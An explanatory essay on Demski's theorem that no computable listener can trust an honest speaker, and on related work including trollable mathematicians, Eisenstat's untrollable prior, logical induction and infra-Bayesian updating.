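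Lévy's zero-one law, a standard theorem of probability, closes the gap without a favored order. As the reports come in, the probability of any event that the complete, infinite record would settle tends to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of records with total probability zero. "The speaker states all the theorems and nothing else" is such an event, and it has a positive probability at the start. There is therefore a possible record along which the listener's confidence in it tends to 1, passing one half after finitely many reports. Demski assumes that the probabilities obey the usual axioms, including the one for infinite sums, as the law requires.

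### Consistency after an update

The fifth step also needs a small repair. It applies minimal consistency to the listener's updated beliefs, but a listener can satisfy the condition at the start and violate it later, so the condition has to cover beliefs after the reports as well. In Demski's setup, the listener can think X and its negation might both be true, because the listener may not have noticed how they are related. Suppose the listener gives 0.1 to both being true, 0.2 to X alone, 0.2 to the negation alone and 0.5 to neither. X and its negation then each have a probability of 0.3, which is allowed. But a report that the listener expects only if both are true raises each probability to 1, which violates the condition.

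However, it can't cover beliefs after every possible report. Read literally, the first condition includes a speaker whose list consists of a sentence and its negation. A listener who trusts this speaker and hears both claims must give each a probability of 1, however much computing power the listener has. The simplest solution is to apply the first condition only to lists with no contradictions, even hidden ones, and let the listener rule out the rest. The proof still works because the theorems of Peano arithmetic form a list with no contradictions.

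With that change, any three of the conditions are compatible, provided "computable beliefs" means beliefs about sentences and about what the speaker will have said by any given time:

| Condition dropped | A listener who meets the other three |
|---|---|
| Rich hypothesis space | Is sure the speaker will only ever say "1 = 1." Gives that sentence a probability of 1, its negation 0, and every other sentence 1/2 |
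| Belief in honesty | Gives every sentence a probability of 1/2, whatever the speaker says |
| Minimal consistency | Gives every sentence a probability of 1 |
| Computable beliefs | Has unlimited computing power, and pairs every list the speaker might give with a consistent description of the world in which everything on it is true |

### How honest the speaker has to be

Demski answers the objection that no real speaker is perfectly honest by saying that the listener only has to consider perfect honesty possible. The argument then applies to the listener's beliefs conditional on the speaker being honest, and he thinks it is just as damaging if those are uncomputable. He adds that the usual treatment of filtered evidence also assumes an honest speaker. The clever arguer with the two boxes, for instance, could leave things out but could not lie.

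The reply weakens the conclusion, however. If the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is honest, the proof shows only that the listener must give theorems a probability of about 0.1 or more. The listener could give every sentence a probability of 1/2, which is easy to compute. Only the listener's beliefs conditional on the speaker being honest would then be uncomputable.

A more radical version of the objection is that all observation is fallible, so a listener need not be able to conceive of perfect honesty. Demski dislikes this response but admits he has no strong argument against it. But ordinary fallibility isn't enough to avoid the result. Suppose the listener trusts each new claim only 90%, however late it comes, and has become 99% confident that the speaker is listing the theorems. Every theorem then has a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, every refutable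 sentence has at most 0.109, and the proof still works. The listener avoids the result only if no fixed level of trust above one half applies to every future claim. Such a listener might trust claims that are quick to check and become steadily less sure about those that take longer.

A reader of the post proposed something similar, a listener who represents the speaker's honesty as well as limited computing power allows. Demski replied that this listener could never even suspect that the speaker was perfectly honest, which he found philosophically unsatisfying.

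### Predicting the speaker and allowing for selection

Other readers thought the argument had little to do with filtered evidence. One asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about which sentences are theorems. For example, if the speaker hasn't reached a theorem T yet, the listener might give a 1% chance to the speaker claiming T and a 99% chance to the speaker claiming its negation.

Demski replied that the axioms of probability don't allow this. The listener assigns more than 50% probability to a hypothesis that implies the speaker will eventually state T, so the listener must also assign more than 50% probability to hearing T. A person might take years to notice what follows from a hypothesis they accept, but a probability distribution includes the consequences from the start.

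The same reader then separated the assumption that the speaker is honest from the assumption that the listener already believes the speaker will make every statement the speaker ever goes on to make. The second assumption seems to cause the problem, and it would be extraordinary to know this about anyone, honest or not.

Another reader replied that the two assumptions cause trouble only in combination. A game with three players illustrates this. Bob and Carol take turns asking Alice questions. Alice answers, the questioner reveals the right answer, and Alice earns a reward if she was correct. Alice can learn to reuse any answer she has already heard, no matter who asks, which amounts to treating the answers as honest. She can also learn to simulate Carol fast enough to answer each of Carol's questions as it comes. But if Bob asks today about a sentence that Carol will reach only in a million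 years, neither skill helps Alice answer now, even though combining the two beliefs would give her the answer.

If believing something means acting well on the supposition that it is true, Alice can believe each of these things without believing both together. Standard probabilities don't allow this. If Alice gives each belief a probability of 0.9, she must give both being true a probability of at least 0.8.

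The proof supports the readers who located the trouble in prediction. Once the listener's confidence has reached 0.6, "the speaker will eventually state X" has a probability of at least 0.6 if X is a theorem and at most 0.4 if it isn't. Those probabilities are already uncomputable, and deriving them requires neither honesty nor consistency. Honesty links the speaker to the subject matter, so any uncertainty about what the speaker will eventually say affects what the listener should believe about arithmetic today. Without that link, the listener could avoid predicting the speaker's distant future and still have computable beliefs about arithmetic.

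Demski conceded much of this, though he maintained that the proof needs honesty and that each of his assumptions is compatible with the listener having a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses. He explained that he had framed the result in terms of filtered evidence because he arrived at it while puzzling over that subject. He thought that, as research, it would be better presented as a limit on how much an untrollable reasoner can learn, meaning a reasoner whose beliefs nobody can move at will by showing it selected theorems.

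The speaker would eventually state every theorem and isn't hiding the tails or the bad inspection reports, so selection in the everyday sense plays almost no part. The result still matters for filtered evidence because listeners correct for selection by keeping a joint model of the world and the speaker's reports, and the proof is about listeners who keep such a model.

### Uncomputable and merely slow

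Demski also considers the objection that his example comes from logic, while most speakers talk about the physical world. He answers that the same difficulty arises in a milder form even if the listener considers only speakers that are finite machines. The listener's beliefs are then computable but may be intractable, which means that a program will eventually produce them, but the time it needs grows so fast that large cases are out of reach. If a probability is uncomputable, no program can give it for every case, however long it runs.

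Suppose a speaker secretly picks two different two-digit primes at random and reports only their product. You know the rule completely, and following it takes one multiplication. The speaker reports 8633, and to find out whether both primes are above 80, you have to work backwards. If you divide by each prime in order, starting with 2, the 24th is 89, which gives 8633 = 89 × 97, so the answer is yes. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the product is so much slower that the designers of the RSA encryption system relied on the difference. In Demski's terms, running a causal model forwards from hidden causes to reports is always efficient, but running it backwards may not be.

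Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, but other reporting rules lead to problems that are. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. Nobody knows whether any NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, a question known as P versus NP.

A speaker tosses 60 coins in private and says "yes" if and only if the first 20 coins meet all the conditions on a published list, such as "coin 3 is heads or coin 8 is tails," or the last 40 coins all land heads. If you hear "yes," how probable is it that the last 40 were all heads?

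Before the report, the probability of 40 heads in a row was about one in a trillion. If no arrangement of the first 20 coins meets all the conditions, the report makes 40 heads certain. If even one arrangement does, it is about a million times likelier than 40 heads, so the probability of 40 heads is at most about one in a million. Computing the probability therefore requires finding out whether the conditions can all hold together. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. A program can try all 1,048,576 arrangements of 20 coins, but with 200 and 400 coins instead of 20 and 40, there are about 10^60 arrangements to try. Even a rough estimate requires solving this problem, because the right answer is either 1 or very close to 0.

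Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, the usual graphical models of causes and effects. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993. These theorems concern the worst cases, and inference is easy in many useful networks. The examples of the ten coin flips and the three doors are small enough for a listener to list every possibility. Demski acknowledges that the orthodox approach remains compelling in practice, because he has no practical example in which Bayes' rule handles filtered evidence badly and another method does better.

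## What the result means for agents smaller than their world

Demski came to filtered evidence from an earlier result about mathematicians. A listener whose beliefs a program can compute, and who updates by Bayes' rule on each theorem they hear, is trollable, meaning someone can push their probability for an undecided sentence up or down at will by showing them only true theorems. The proof in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant relies on little more than the fact that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences.

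### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

Let x be an undecided sentence that the listener considers possible but not certain. The listener handles "and," "or" and "not" correctly and gives every theorem a probability above 0.

The speaker first needs a theorem t that the listener thinks is at most 50% likely if x is true. Some theorem must have a probability below 0.51 given x, because otherwise a program could use the listener's probabilities to do the impossible sorting. The same argument, applied to a listener who has learned x and that theorem, gives a second theorem with a probability below 0.51 given both. The statement that both theorems are true is itself a theorem, and its probability given x is below 0.27.

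The speaker then announces "x implies t." This is itself a theorem, because t is. If x is false, the implication holds automatically, and if x is true, it holds only if t does:

P(x implies t | not x) = 1

P(x implies t | x) = P(t | x) ≤ 1/2

The likelihood ratio is at most 1/2, so the odds of x fall by at least half. A program can also calculate the listener's new beliefs, so the speaker can find another theorem and repeat the process. Ten such announcements reduce even odds to 1:1024 or lower. To raise the odds, the speaker instead announces "not-x implies u" for some theorem u that the listener thinks is at most 50% likely if x is false. Each announcement of this kind at least doubles the odds of x.

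Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. Given the axiom of choice, a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that can be reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this learns only a true implication, but may well start to doubt the axiom.

The speaker can also drive the probability of x toward 0 without choosing the theorems carefully, by announcing all of them one by one, in any order, with "x implies" in front of each. After n announcements, the combined likelihood ratio is the probability, given x, that the first n theorems are all true. If that probability stayed above some positive number forever, then at some point a listener who learned x and the theorems so far would assign every remaining theorem a probability of at least 0.9, and a program could again do the impossible sorting.

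The listener can also be misled about a sentence that someone will eventually prove, and can be nearly certain that it is false until the proof arrives. Demski was less worried about hostile speakers than about mathematicians misleading themselves. A mathematician's own search also produces theorems in some order, and an unlucky order misleads the mathematician just as a hostile speaker would.

A colleague of Demski's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the listener here conditions naively, using the theorem but ignoring how someone came to present it. If someone shows you balls from a ball pit, your conclusions about the colors in the pit should depend on how they picked the balls. Similarly, a listener who expects a troll to present evidence against x should barely react to it. Demski did not yet know how to model this.

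### A prior that resists trolling

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents Sam Eisenstat's way of taking the source into account. Eisenstat's listener imagines that Nature announces sentences one at a time. Nature draws each sentence at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance, and redraws any that contradicts earlier ones by the logic of "and," "or" and "not." The listener's probability for a sentence x is the probability that Nature will announce x at some point. When the listener hears a fifth theorem, they update on the event that Nature's fifth announcement was this sentence, which is a simple form of conditioning on the report.

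As long as the announcements have not settled x, either x or its negation could come next. Therefore

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x)

Suppose μ gives x and its negation 1% each. A troll can still lower the probability of x by announcing "x implies t," because Nature might later announce not-t, which would rule out x. But however many implications the troll has announced, there is at least a 1% chance that the next sentence will be x, so the odds of x can't fall below 1:99. The listener's beliefs also eventually settle, and where they settle depends only on which sentences Nature announces, not on their order.

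Eisenstat's listener can trust the speaker, avoid flat contradictions and have computable beliefs, which are three of the four conditions that Demski later proved incompatible. It lacks the fourth, a rich hypothesis space, because it is sure that Nature will eventually settle every sentence and so assigns probability 0 to a speaker who lists only the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

The drawback Demski names is that the listener cannot learn hidden regularities in what the speaker says. With this prior, the listener avoids the problem of an unknown reporting rule by assuming one and never revising it. If the first thousand announcements are all about prime numbers, the listener still expects the next one to be a fresh draw from μ. In the ball pit, this listener could see nothing but blue balls for an hour and never suspect that someone was picking them out.

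The protection is also weak for most sentences. As a reader of Demski's illustrated version pointed out, the values of μ sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a value of 1% or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more. For a sentence with a value of one in a trillion, the bound allows swings between near certainty that it is true and near certainty that it is false. You can choose a finite list of important sentences to protect, but a single pattern in arithmetic can have infinitely many instances, and there may be no good reason to protect some rather than others.

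### Predicting reports without knowing what lies behind them

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world and cannot store a complete, accurate model of it. Demski and Garrabrant add that even an agent that knew the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe could work out only some of what follows from them. A standard Bayesian, by contrast, knows every consequence of every hypothesis.

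If the truth isn't among a Bayesian's hypotheses, their beliefs may never settle. An example from Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) works with Yudkowsky's coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the listener considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 2/3 or 1/3 of the time. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, the listener returns to even odds between the two hypotheses, and the next flip moves their probability that the coin favors heads to 2/3 or 1/3.

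Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian who scores predictions in bits can fall behind any one of their hypotheses by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's initial probability. For example, a hypothesis that starts at 1/1024 can never get more than 10 bits ahead. This guarantee doesn't cover the Bayesian's beliefs about hidden variables or causes.

Demski's result about honest speakers shows that an agent can be good at predicting its observations but unable to have coherent, computable beliefs about what causes them, even when the truth is among its hypotheses. A listener can learn to predict the next statement of a speaker who is listing theorems, but if they also trust the speaker, no program can calculate what they should believe about arithmetic.

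### The orthodox Bayesian and the skeptic

Demski has argued both sides of what to do about this, in imagined conversations between an orthodox Bayesian and a skeptic.

The orthodox Bayesian can accept the theorem and still keep the rule of conditioning on the report. The rule defines the right answer, and approximating that answer with limited computing power is a separate question. Demski and Garrabrant themselves defend studying procedures that nobody could run, because these procedures can help explain the ones people use. Until someone describes a practical case in which another method handles filtered evidence better, the Bayesian has little reason to switch.

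The skeptic can reply that the ideal gives a small agent too little guidance, because every program has to violate at least one of Demski's four conditions and the ideal doesn't specify which one to give up. The usual justification for the ideal also fails for small agents. Bayesians often argue that anyone who breaks their rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But following the rules protects only people who know all the consequences of their beliefs. As Demski and Garrabrant note, someone who has worked out consequences you haven't can still sell you bets that are sure to lose.

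*Radical Probabilism* presents an argument about the coin between a Bayesian and the skeptic, here the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The Bayesian's remedy is a better prior that allows for every possible bias. Jeffrey responds with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The overall proportion of heads keeps swinging between about 0.17 and 0.83, so the estimated bias never settles. The Bayesian adds hypotheses in which the flips depend on each other. Jeffrey answers that this could go on indefinitely, because the real world is too big to be among anyone's hypotheses. The Bayesian replies that they don't need the truth, only a best hypothesis to converge on, but Jeffrey points out that there may not be one.

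Demski doesn't know who would win this game of counterexamples and patches. He suspects that any prior that guarantees convergence for a rich enough range of observations will "either be really dumb, or uncomputable." Eisenstat's prior is computable, but it ignores every pattern in the speaker's choices.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the uncomputable option. It describes Bayesian agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents can have the true world among their hypotheses, even when it contains other agents like them, because they consult a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox. No ordinary computer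 could do what the oracle does, and the paper presents its agents as idealized.

### Changing beliefs without Bayes' rule

Jeffrey's own view, radical probabilism, keeps the laws of probability at any one moment but doesn't require every change of belief to be a Bayesian update on an observation. The Dutch book argument for always updating by Bayes' rule assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how you will update. You often can't know this yourself, because you can't foresee the result of a calculation you haven't finished. Beliefs must still obey conservation of expected evidence and eventually settle.

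This allows a listener to use a report without modeling how it came about. Demski imagines asking two experts whether humans or aliens made an ancient object. A metallurgist's tests favor humans by 4:1, and an anthropologist thinks the style favors aliens by 2:1. Together these give 2:1 for humans, so if your prior odds were 3:1, you end up at 6:1. The order doesn't matter, and you don't need to know what either expert saw. You could likewise treat a clever arguer's speech as worth perhaps 1.2:1. But you still have to judge that ratio, and Jeffrey's theory has no formula for it.

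Logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues introduced in 2016, is a specific procedure that fits Jeffrey's view. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes it as a market in mathematical sentences. Each sentence's daily price serves as its probability, while a slow process of deduction reveals more and more theorems. The prices must keep any trader with a polynomial-time strategy and a limited amount at risk from making unlimited profit.

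This prevents endless trolling. If the price of x kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time, without limit. So the price must eventually stop swinging like this. But the definition allows finite profits, so a troll could still cause many swings before the price settles. The prices on any given day also follow the laws of probability only approximately.

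Prices in a market like this could come to reflect a selective speaker's record. Suppose boxes sell for 80 cents on the dollar after the arguer's speeches, but only half of them hold a diamond when the buyers open them. A trader who sells after every speech makes 30 cents a box on average. That profit can't last forever, so prices after speeches have to fall, even if nobody works out the arguer's reporting rule. But if the buyers never open the boxes, the trader never collects, and nothing forces prices down.

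### Hypotheses that leave things out

A listener can also use incomplete hypotheses, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis becomes a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the plan whose worst result across the set is best. The listener can then consider the hypothesis "Everything this speaker says is true" without predicting what the speaker will say. This avoids assigning probabilities to statements the speaker might make in the distant future, the step that caused the trouble in Demski's proof.

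Suppose you hear that flips 4, 6 and 9 of the ten coin flips were heads. You know that the speaker is truthful, but nothing else about the rule they use to decide what to report. If they would say this only when the other seven flips are tails, the probability that the coin favors heads is 0.06. If they would say it only when all ten are heads, the probability is 0.999. Unless you average over the possible rules, you can't arrive at a single probability between the two.

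You can still make decisions without knowing the speaker's reporting rule. Suppose you can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin favors heads. If you plan to buy it whatever the speaker says, you gain 10 cents on average under every reporting rule. If you plan to refuse it after hearing about flips 4, 6 and 9, you gain less on average if the speaker's rule is to mention those flips only after ten heads. The cautious plan is therefore to buy the ticket and ignore the report.

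Once you have heard the report, the worst case is a probability of 0.06, which might tempt you to drop this plan. The infra-Bayesian update is meant to prevent this. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the update records what the plan would have earned if the agent had observed something else, so that later choices fit the original plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the update is the same as Bayes' rule. So you can learn more from the report when you know more about the speaker's rule.

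Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices with finitely many outcomes. In the worst case, it performed better than a standard Bayesian agent.

Incomplete hypotheses can still be hard to compute with. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner who repeatedly picks an option while an opponent controls everything that the true hypothesis leaves open. They compare the learner's results with the best result that someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. In the special case where the hypotheses are linear equations and the options and outcomes each form a ball, they found a polynomial-time method whose total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. But if the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, finding the best option is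 NP-hard even for a learner who already knows the true hypothesis, so there is no fast way to do it unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

### Partisan news as a practical test

In 2023, a LessWrong reader proposed a practical example, which Demski had lacked, of Bayes' rule failing on filtered evidence. Two political camps each have many news sources, some reliable and some not, and all of them report selectively. If you accept one camp's view, you will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. The reader argued that a single report could flip you from one view to the other, and that working out which report should do so is computationally intractable. The argument relied on the theorems that exact and approximate inference in Bayesian networks are NP-hard.

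Those theorems show that some networks are hard, but not that this one is. Another reader asked for a precise definition of the network and a proof, neither of which the post contained. The simplest version is easy. If the only question is which camp is mostly right, and the sources are independent once you know the answer, you can multiply the odds by one likelihood ratio per source, so a thousand sources take a thousand multiplications. A hard version would need many claims that depend on each other in complicated ways.

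A third reader objected that if the problem is just that all updating is intractable, it has little to do with partisan news. The proposer replied that approximate updating is fast when every probability in the network stays well away from 0 and 1, and that two competing worldviews cause the trouble. The reply weakens the example, because few news sources are certain to be right or wrong.

The proposal also doesn't include a better method. If the right answer is hard to compute, it is hard for everyone who wants it, whether or not they use Bayes' rule. The example describes a common situation, but Demski's practical failure case is still missing.
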